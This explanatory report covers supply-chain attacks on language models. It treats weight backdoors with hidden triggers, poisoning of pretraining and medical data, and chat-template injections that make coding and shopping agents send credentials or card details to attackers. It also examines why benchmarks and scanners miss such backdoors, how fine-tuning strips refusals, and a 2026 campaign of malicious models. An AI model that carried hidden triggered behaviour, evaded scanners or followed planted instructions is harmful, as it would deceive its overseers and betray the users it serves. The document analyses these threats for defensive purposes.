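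A language model learns from examples that pair an input with a desired output. Training measures how unlikely the model considers the desired output, then adjusts the weights to make it more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which the input contains a trigger and the output is the attacker's chosen response. Training then minimises a total error with two parts:

total error = Σ error(model(x), y) + Σ error(model(x + t), y*)

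The first sum covers ordinary examples, with input x and correct output y. The second covers poisoned examples, where t is the trigger and y* is the attacker's response. A model whose weights keep both sums low answers normally without the trigger and gives the attacker's response with it. The attacker needs the ordinary examples too, because without them the model might learn to give the attacker's response to every input, and users would notice.

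*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, shows how precisely an attacker can set this condition. The researcher trained models to repair vulnerable code and also to insert one extra line when the code comes from the Linux kernel. In this demonstration, the line only prints a message. The models detect kernel code from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret trigger word to search for. The training included other C projects and other operating-system kernels as counterexamples, so that only Linux code would trigger the insertion.

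Planting a backdoor in an AI model can be cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports on a July 2026 test by Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security firm Semgrep. After training on ten poisoned examples, her model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

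In October 2026, press accounts described an even cheaper backdoor in an open-weight model that ran inside a coding agent. The original source is ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by Prince Chaddha. He backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent the project's credentials to a server the researchers controlled. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb's commentary on the work, puts the cost at under $50 and the share of parameters trained at about 0.6%.

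Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to hijack coding agents.

### Why benchmarks miss it

A benchmark measures a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. If no question contains the trigger, the backdoored model answers them all normally. Even if one question in a thousand contained it, a wrong answer would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

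AISLE's models would be harder still to catch this way. They repair the kernel code correctly even when the backdoor is active, so they would get full marks on a benchmark that used kernel code but tested only whether the repair worked. To catch the extra line, someone would have to look for changes that the task did not require.

Tanveer measured how small the side effects of a backdoor can be. He altered roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2 model, or about 0.0002%. After 332 seconds of training, the model produced a chosen marker word in response to the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the original and altered models ranked the same next token first at every position he checked. The average KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero when predictions are identical, was 0.000015. Two copies of the older GPT-2 model, trained identically except for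 their random starting values, had a divergence of 0.0566, nearly 3,800 times as high.

Eight prompts are too few to show that the altered Phi-2 behaves normally on all inputs. The GPT-2 comparison involves a different model, and the same method disturbed GPT-2 badly, with a divergence of 0.926. The experiment shows that a backdoor can have very small side effects, but it doesn't show that most backdoors do.

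### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

A tester could feed the model random text and watch for strange responses. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible sequences is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

A million random tests cover at most a million of the 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so the probability of finding the trigger is about one in a billion. Trying every sequence at a thousand tests a second would take almost 32,000 years.

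This calculation makes four assumptions:

- Exactly one sequence sets off the backdoor.
- The tester picks three-token sequences at random, and all are equally likely.
- The trigger works wherever the tester puts it.
- The tester recognises the attacker's response.

In practice, the odds may be much better or much worse. If a thousand variants of the trigger also work, such as versions with different capitals or punctuation, the probability rises to one in a million. Attackers may also choose a phrase that victims will type without prompting. In one experiment in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was "please answer precisely". Random tokens would almost never produce that phrase, but a tester who tried a million common requests might well find it.

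The count of sequences does not apply to a trigger like AISLE's, which is a kind of project rather than a string. Random text would never activate it, but a single file from the Linux kernel might.

The weakest assumption may be that the tester will recognise the response. A marker word is easy to spot, but a wrong answer may not be. When Fogel and colleagues asked a compromised model what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him, it answered medicine instead of the priesthood. A tester who didn't know the correct answer could find the trigger without realising it.

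### What scanners can detect

A tester who has the weights can use them to look for a backdoor instead of guessing. Trigger-reconstruction methods analyse the model to find tokens that have an unusually strong effect on it, then test those tokens. Weight-scanning methods look for unusual patterns in the weights or compare them with a trusted original. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a scanner for open-weight models.

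Tanveer's scanner combines several of these methods and can work without the original model. He tried it on 22 models, five of them backdoored and 17 clean. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones. The detection and false-alarm rates therefore depend on which label a company treats as an alarm:

| Label treated as an alarm | Backdoored models detected | False alarms on clean models |
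|---|---|---|
| "Backdoored" only | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 17 (0%) |
| "Suspicious" or "backdoored" | 5 of 5 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |

The top row looks good, but the sample is small. Four detections out of five are statistically compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to 99%. With no false alarms among 17 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones. The scanner did not clear any of the clean models, so a company cannot use it to decide which models are safe to install. It is more useful for gathering evidence about a model that somebody already suspects, which is how Tanveer presents it.

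Comparing a model with a trusted original gives stronger evidence. In the altered Phi-2, the comparison revealed a block of weights with an unusually large change. But a comparison helps only if the two models should be nearly identical, and people often download a model because somebody has changed it. One popular change, abliteration, removes a model's ability to refuse requests. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. All of them have different weights from their originals, so finding a difference does not show whether somebody also added a backdoor.

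Harabor and colleagues also tried to disable backdoors without finding the triggers. On 16 backdoored models, they used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. A direction based on six general questions from earlier work on detecting backdoors did no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

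### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can get the same effect without changing the weights. The chat template that formats the model's input is a small program that can include conditions, so an attacker can add a rule that inserts hidden instructions whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The model follows these instructions as though they came from its operator. In GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers, the template is in the same file as the weights.

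Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu tested this on 18 models from seven families. They ran each model with the clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase. When the phrase was present, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

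Larger models tended to follow the hidden instructions more reliably. Accuracy fell to 19% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and to 0.2% for the largest (70 billion). The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but say they have not shown that one causes the other. Some models were exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which still answered 68% of the questions correctly.

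In another test, the hidden instructions told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80%, which is true of only the first two. Without the trigger, no model produced the address.

Inference engines are the programs that load and run models. The researchers repeated their tests on four of them (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) using three of the 18 models. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, which the researchers had expected because each engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

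The researchers also tested the attack on AI agents using AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. It succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, but in at most 0.8% without the trigger. The researchers say the attack usually failed on Qwen3-8B because the model focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it refused. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent test payment-card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally.

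According to the paper, the attack bypassed every defence tested. One defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on a second set of agent tasks, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks. The other defences made little difference. They look for hostile text in users' messages or web pages, and the altered template adds its instructions elsewhere.

### Who checks the templates

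Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose automated scans raised no warning. The scans look for known malware and unsafe file formats, while a chat template is plain text. The researchers then removed the models. They had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company decided within a week that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they download. Pillar Security (2025) published the technique that July and added that an attacker could make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one.

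A company can extract the template from its copy of a model file and compare it with the one the model's original maker published. This catches any added condition but also flags every legitimate change, and organisations often customise templates. A scanner could instead search for suspicious combinations, such as a condition on the user's words followed by new instructions. Fogel and colleagues say this would have caught their own templates, although an attacker could disguise the text.

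Human review of templates may be practical. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 different templates. A small team could read them all and then read only new ones.

### The November 2026 campaign

Real attackers were using the technique by late 2026. On 26 November, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models with 2,428 downloads by the following day and attributed them to two attackers.

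An account called Mir2k published two of the models, both advertised as uncensored. Each file contained a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. The program could steal passwords and record keystrokes, but at first nothing in the model would start it. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost of a Japanese news report, dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November. On 26 November, the account changed both models' chat templates. After that, the models began their replies with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

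Before the change, the Mir2k models were a real example of process failing alone. A downloaded file would have matched the one on Mir2k's page and the model answered normally, but the file also contained a hidden program that its publisher hadn't disclosed. After the change, the behaviour was wrong too. A company that had recorded the file's hash on 20 November and refused any other version would have kept the hidden program but never received the template that led users to start it, while a company that always installed the newest version would have received both.

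The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. Their templates contained an instruction, activated by a trigger phrase, for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script did, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

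Düzgün's headline puts the number of victims at more than 2,400, but that figure, like the LiteLLM figures, counts downloads. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file before 26 November and did not update it had a program that never ran. Even with the new template, chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran the command, as the iXBT report makes clear. HeadTopics wrongly implies that loading the new template was enough. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably much smaller than the number of downloads.

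Almost all the evidence comes from Düzgün. The Russian and Japanese reports repeat his findings, as does 黃's article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. None of them describes an independent examination of the files. The best outside support is 黃's report that Hugging Face removed all five repositories after someone notified it, by which time downloads had reached 2,807. The removal suggests that the company accepted the finding, but a published analysis would be stronger confirmation.

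### Why five is not the rate of compromise

Five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories is about 1.5 per million. But all five were GGUF files, and Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with such files in April. Among those repositories, the rate is about 28 per million.

Neither figure measures how likely a company is to download a compromised model. Düzgün's results concern two techniques, malicious chat templates and programs hidden after the weights. The count covers only public models that Hugging Face or the attackers had not already removed. Well-disguised templates may also have escaped notice. Five is therefore a lower bound for these techniques alone.

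The count would miss other attacks on the same platform. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security firm JFrog found 3,501 malicious pages on Hugging Face a few days after Düzgün's scan. The pages were Spaces, which normally host demonstrations of AI models. They sent visitors through GitHub to an outside site that offered password-stealing software, so a search of model files would not have detected them. Hugging Face disabled the pages.

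The scan would also miss backdoors in the weights, such as those that AISLE, Chaddha and Paxton-Fear created, because the files can be well formed and have clean templates. To count these backdoors, somebody would have to run a weight scanner on millions of models. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the scanner would wrongly flag about 33,000 of the repositories in Düzgün's scan, and investigators would have to examine every flagged repository to find the few with backdoors.

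## Availability losses

A component is available if the people entitled to use it can do so when they need it and it works well enough for the job. Quality matters here because AI systems often keep running when they fail. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a dashboard can show normal response times while the answers get worse. A company therefore has to decide beforehand what quality it needs. If its assistant must find the right contract clause for 90% of requests, a fall from 97% to 93% is a nuisance, but a fall to 80% is an availability loss.

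The company's staff could lose their assistant in four ways. An attacker could destroy or disable a component, for example by deleting the contract index. An attacker could also degrade one. In 2024, for example, a cryptocurrency miner hidden in the Ultralytics image-recognition library used its victims' processing power. The company could withdraw a working component it no longer trusted, perhaps on suspicion alone. Finally, the outside provider could replace its hosted model with one that handles contracts badly and stop offering the old one.

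### A backdoor that produces gibberish

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that an attacker may need only a small number of documents to disable a model on demand. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when its input contains a trigger phrase.

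The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

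To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because such a rise made the text noticeably worse.

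Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well across model sizes, even though their share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

Smaller tests showed the same pattern. The researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training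 steps with poisoned examples to learn such behavior, however many clean steps come between them.

The gibberish backdoor attacks integrity and causes a loss of availability. Suppose the company's assistant runs on a model with this backdoor, and a supplier sends a contract that contains the trigger. The company has had an integrity loss since the day it installed the model. The availability loss begins when the index first returns the passage with the trigger and an employee gets a page of nonsense. The server still replies on time, so a monitor that checks only for outages would not detect the problem. If the trigger instead made the model give a plausible but false delivery date, the employee would probably use it. That would be an integrity loss, with no loss of availability until somebody noticed and switched the assistant off.

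Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In their language-switching test, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They studied only a few simple behaviours, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

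### What later experiments found

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an AI agent call tools without the user's knowledge. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Backdoors began to work often at about 1,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and a company should not use it as a general safety threshold.

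Clean data may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a set of poisoned examples too small to create a backdoor alone could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. When a model is trained only on poisoned examples, nothing in the data distinguishes the trigger from other features of the input. The clean examples lack the trigger and have normal responses, so they help the model link the bad response to the trigger. *SilentCall* found a related effect. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts.

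Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then post-trained them as agents using only clean data. The backdoors survived and worked more often in the larger models. But in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the backdoor rarely worked.

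*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite effect of model size. Its poisoned text made models prefer one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of that bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning on clean data can correct a preference that shows up in ordinary answers but may not change the response to a trigger that never appears in that data. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

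An attacker who wants to make a model worse for everybody, without a trigger, faces a harder task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results fitted a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are fitted to the data, and both change with model size and training time. If they stayed fixed, putting the same 250 documents in a dataset 20 times as large would reduce the damage by a factor of 20ᵃ, which is 20 if a is 1 and 400 if a is 2. A larger training dataset therefore gives some protection against general degradation, but little or none against a triggered failure.

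### The deletion that failed

In July 2025 an attacker added commands to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, that were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reported that the attacker obtained an overly permissive GitHub token and used it to add code to the public repository of the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The build system then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

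According to AWS, the code deleted nothing because it contained a syntax error. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217*, the Croatian copy of the public vulnerability record, says that the code ran when the extension started but could not call Amazon Q's command-line tool. The record rates the effect on integrity as low and on availability as none. Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 had an altered component, so there was a loss of integrity even though the attack failed.

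AWS changed its account within two days. It first described an attempted code change that had affected no end users, according to a surviving copy of the statement on thenote.app (2025). In its updated bulletin of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had reached customers but maintained, based on its own inspection, that the code had changed nothing in their systems.

A bug had the opposite effect in the LiteLLM attack, where it turned an attempt to steal passwords into a frozen laptop.

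### Withdrawal as a loss

AWS removed version 1.84.0 from distribution and told customers to stop using it. A customer who updated at once lost a few minutes, because version 1.85.0 was ready. Other withdrawals have lasted longer. PyPI kept LiteLLM in quarantine for hours, and LAION took down its LAION-5B image dataset after researchers found child abuse images in it.

Even a justified withdrawal is an availability loss, as when the hospital in the earlier example switches off its triage model. How long users go without the tool depends partly on the company's records. AWS published the hash of the bad version, so a company that had recorded the hashes of its installed extensions could check within minutes whether it was affected. A company without such a list would have to inspect every developer's machine, and might tell everyone to stop using the assistant in the meantime.

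A company may also withdraw a component that nobody has compromised. An attacker could cause this by falsely announcing a backdoor. The company would struggle to disprove the claim, because tests and scanners cannot reliably show that a model has no backdoor. Its staff would be unable to use the model for as long as the doubt lasted.

### How a missing model becomes a malicious one

Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its publisher's name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes its account, Hugging Face lets anyone register the old publisher name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could use this. Their example is an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images.

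If DentalAI deletes its account, clinics whose software fetches DentalAI/toothfAIry get a "not found" error, which is an availability loss. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry, the software downloads that model, which is an integrity loss. Because the error has disappeared, a clinic's engineers may think the publisher has fixed the problem.

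If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The clinics' requests keep working even after the buyer deletes the DentalAI account. But if an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the clinics get the attacker's malicious model instead, without an outage or any other warning.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that would open a remote connection to the machine running it. Deploying the model on Vertex AI gave them access to a container with limited permissions. On Azure, they got the permissions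 of the deployed service, which could give an attacker a first foothold in a customer's account. They removed the malicious code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks deployment of any it finds. This protects the integrity of customers' systems but reduces availability, because a customer who needs an abandoned model can no longer deploy it from the catalogue. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

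### Why going back is difficult

When an update to ordinary software causes trouble, engineers can usually reinstall the previous version because a lockfile records the exact package versions that worked together. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack an equivalent, because a lockfile lists software packages but not which model each adapter or index depends on, or which prompts suit a particular model's style of output.

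Suppose the company finds a backdoor in version 3 of its language model and wants to return to version 2, which it has kept. The adapter that its engineers trained for version 3 won't work properly with version 2, and if they deleted the earlier adapter, they have to train it again. They also rewrote the prompts for version 3, which formats its answers differently, and adjusted the filters that check those answers. It could therefore take days to get the assistant working again, even though restoring the model file takes minutes.

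If the engineers return to an old embedding model, the saved index that matches it will lack every contract added after it was saved. They must process those contracts with the old model before staff can search them.

A company needs to keep old versions of each component and record which ones it tested together, so that its engineers can identify a tested combination during an incident. With three saved versions of each of five components (model, adapter, embedding model, prompts and filters), there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and the company may have tested only three of them.

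Operators may not know which change to reverse. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers got worse over two weeks. During that time, its operators re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model, tightened a filter and edited the main prompt. Unless they had logged which versions produced each answer, they would have to undo the changes one at a time and compare the results.

A company that uses a hosted model can restore its own prompts and filters, but only the provider can restore the old model, and the provider may no longer serve it. Customers who relied on GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers were in this position. Cesarano and Monperrus propose contracts that commit a provider to keeping a particular version available, with cryptographic evidence of which version it is serving. Without such a contract, a company can prepare by testing its prompts on a second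 model before it needs one.

### Pinning versions and keeping copies

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a Hugging Face model to a specific commit, so that software fetches only that saved state of the model's repository. A version label's owner can move it to a different commit, as the attackers did with Trivy's labels, but a commit's identifier depends on its contents. If somebody takes over a publisher's name and uploads a different model, a request for the old commit fails instead of delivering the substitute. For sensitive systems, the researchers recommend checking the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the company controls.

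| Event | Fetch the newest version by name | Fetch a pinned commit | Use a local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher deletes its account | Download fails | Download fails | System keeps working |
| An attacker registers the old name | System gets the substitute | Download fails | System keeps working |
| The publisher releases a malicious update | System gets the update | System keeps the old version | System keeps the old version |
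| The publisher fixes a security flaw | System gets the fix | System misses the fix until someone changes the pin | System misses the fix until someone replaces the copy |

The main expense of pinning versions is usually the work of following security announcements and deciding when to update, rather than storage. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a dozen versions need less than 200. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software behind its Amazon Q editor plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the plugin could run commands hidden in the project's settings. Version 1.65.0 fixed the flaw, but a company that had pinned an earlier version would still have it.

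Pinning a component to one version can also keep a compromised version in use. AWS warned that the malicious code in version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension remained in existing installations, and told customers to update any copies or modified versions they had made. A company that had pinned 1.84.0 to avoid bad updates would have kept the malicious code.

A company could wait a few days before installing each update, in the hope that others will find any malware first. A one-day wait would have avoided the LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which were available for about two and a half hours. A week's wait might not have helped with the Mir2k models on Hugging Face, because the hidden program was in one of the files for 12 days before a researcher reported it. Waiting also delays security fixes. If a library has five security fixes a year, a seven-day wait adds up to 35 days in which attackers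 can read about a flaw the company has not yet fixed. The company can shorten this by installing urgent fixes early, provided someone checks that they are genuine, since an attacker can call a malicious release a security update.

Some components need updating more often than others. Software that handles untrusted files or connects to the internet needs frequent fixes, so keeping a routing library or editor plugin pinned to the same version for a long time is risky. A weights file in a format that cannot contain code rarely needs a security fix, and changing it can disrupt the adapter, prompts and filters built around it. The company should therefore keep a tested local copy of its weights and rarely change it, but review its software pins every week or so.

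## Safety losses

A safety loss is harm to people, property or the environment. Investigators can usually assess the other losses from files, logs and servers, but to establish a safety loss they have to find out what happened to a patient, a building or a river.

It is clearer to count a property loss as a safety loss only when the damage is physical, as in a factory fire. The LiteLLM malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, and any money stolen from them is better treated as a cost of the confidentiality loss.

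The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a broader category, the AI incident. Its definition, reproduced in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, covers events that "directly or indirectly" lead to injury or to harm to health, property, communities or the environment. It also covers violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. A leak of medical records could be an OECD incident even if it hurt nobody, because it violated the patients' right to privacy. In the five-part scheme, the leak is a confidentiality loss and becomes a safety loss only if somebody comes to harm.

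### From an altered component to an injury

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to suggest drug doses, and somebody has altered the assistant's model. The model suggests ten times the right dose of one drug, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient receives it and falls ill. The hospital has a chance to prevent the injury at each step.

| Link | What can stop it | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
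| Altered component to altered output | Staff check the file's hash and compare the model's answers with those of the previous version | The maker itself published the altered file, and the tests leave out the affected drug |
| Altered output to decision | A filter compares the dose with a drug database, or the doctor notices the mistake | The database lacks the drug, and the doctor is in a hurry |
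| Decision to harm | A pharmacist checks the prescription, or the infusion pump refuses doses above a limit | Somebody set the pump's limit too high |

The expected number of patients who receive a wrong dose is the number of prescriptions multiplied by the chance of failure at each link. With invented figures, suppose the model gets 1% of 10,000 doses wrong, doctors accept 5% of the wrong doses, and the pharmacist and pump together miss 10% of those:

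10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 patients

The last figure assumes that the pharmacist checks the dose independently. If the pharmacist looks up the dose in the same assistant and the pump has no limit, almost every wrong dose the doctor accepts will reach a patient, and the expected number rises to about five. An assistant that sets the pump itself would bypass both the doctor and the pharmacist.

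### False medical text in training data

Alber and colleagues tested the first link in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they used the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics came up in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing medical misinformation and put it in modified copies of the Pile. At first they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. Models trained on these copies gave more false information about the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

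When the researchers then lowered the share of false text to 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that the 0.001% is a share of all the training tokens, most of which have nothing to do with medicine. If the documents that mention the 60 topics are of average length, the false text amounts to about one part in 4,500 of their text.

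*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that for the same 0.001%, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%. This figure is not interchangeable with the 7%, because an answer can be wrong without being harmful. The 7% is also hard to interpret because TechSpot does not give the error rate of an unpoisoned model.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, probably because medical benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice exam questions. A model may pick the right option from a list but write something false when a patient asks an open question, and the exams may include few questions on the poisoned topics. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of poisoning needs no trigger, so a tester who asks about the right topic can see the damage.

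The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker needs the same share of the larger dataset, 0.001%, which is 20 million tokens or 500 per article. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, but they studied behaviour that appears only after a trigger. That result may not apply here, because false claims about a drug have to compete with the accurate text about it.

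Further training and careful prompting did not repair the poisoned models. The researchers therefore built a filter for the next link in the chain. It finds medical terms in an answer and compares the phrases with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the filter's recall (the share of harmful answers it caught) was 91.9%, and its F1 score was 85.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful:

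F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These figures imply a precision of about 80%. For every 1,000 harmful answers, the filter would catch 919, miss 81 and wrongly flag about 225 harmless answers. In a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test, a larger proportion of the filter's warnings would be false.

Carew points out in a commentary for doctors that the study used only one training dataset. No patient acted on the answers. The study is good evidence that a small amount of false text can alter a model's output, but it did not test the later links.

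Later work found similar weaknesses at other points. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025) used real patient data to test models on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Both open and proprietary models were vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data and to malicious instructions in their input. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. Hidden instructions led the models to recommend unsafe treatment in 94.4% of trials. Some of the recommendations were for pregnant patients to take drugs such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects.

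A hostile plugin or an altered chat template could insert malicious instructions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. It recommends isolating retrieved content and checking its source.

### Copies that lose their safeguards

A modified copy of a model may answer dangerous requests that the original refuses, even if nobody has planted hidden behaviour in it. Such a copy lacks a safeguard that people expect because of the original's name and reputation.

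Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its development, and later training can undo this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small proportion of the weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 adversarial examples, and that others weakened a Llama 2 model's safeguards just by training it on primary-school maths problems.

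The maker of a maths model may therefore weaken its refusals by accident, which would be a nonmalicious fault. If somebody deliberately strips the refusals from a copy of a model and passes it off as the original, that causes an integrity loss. In both cases the original's safety tests provide little evidence about the modified model's safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that no mechanism ensures that anyone tests derived models before people use them.

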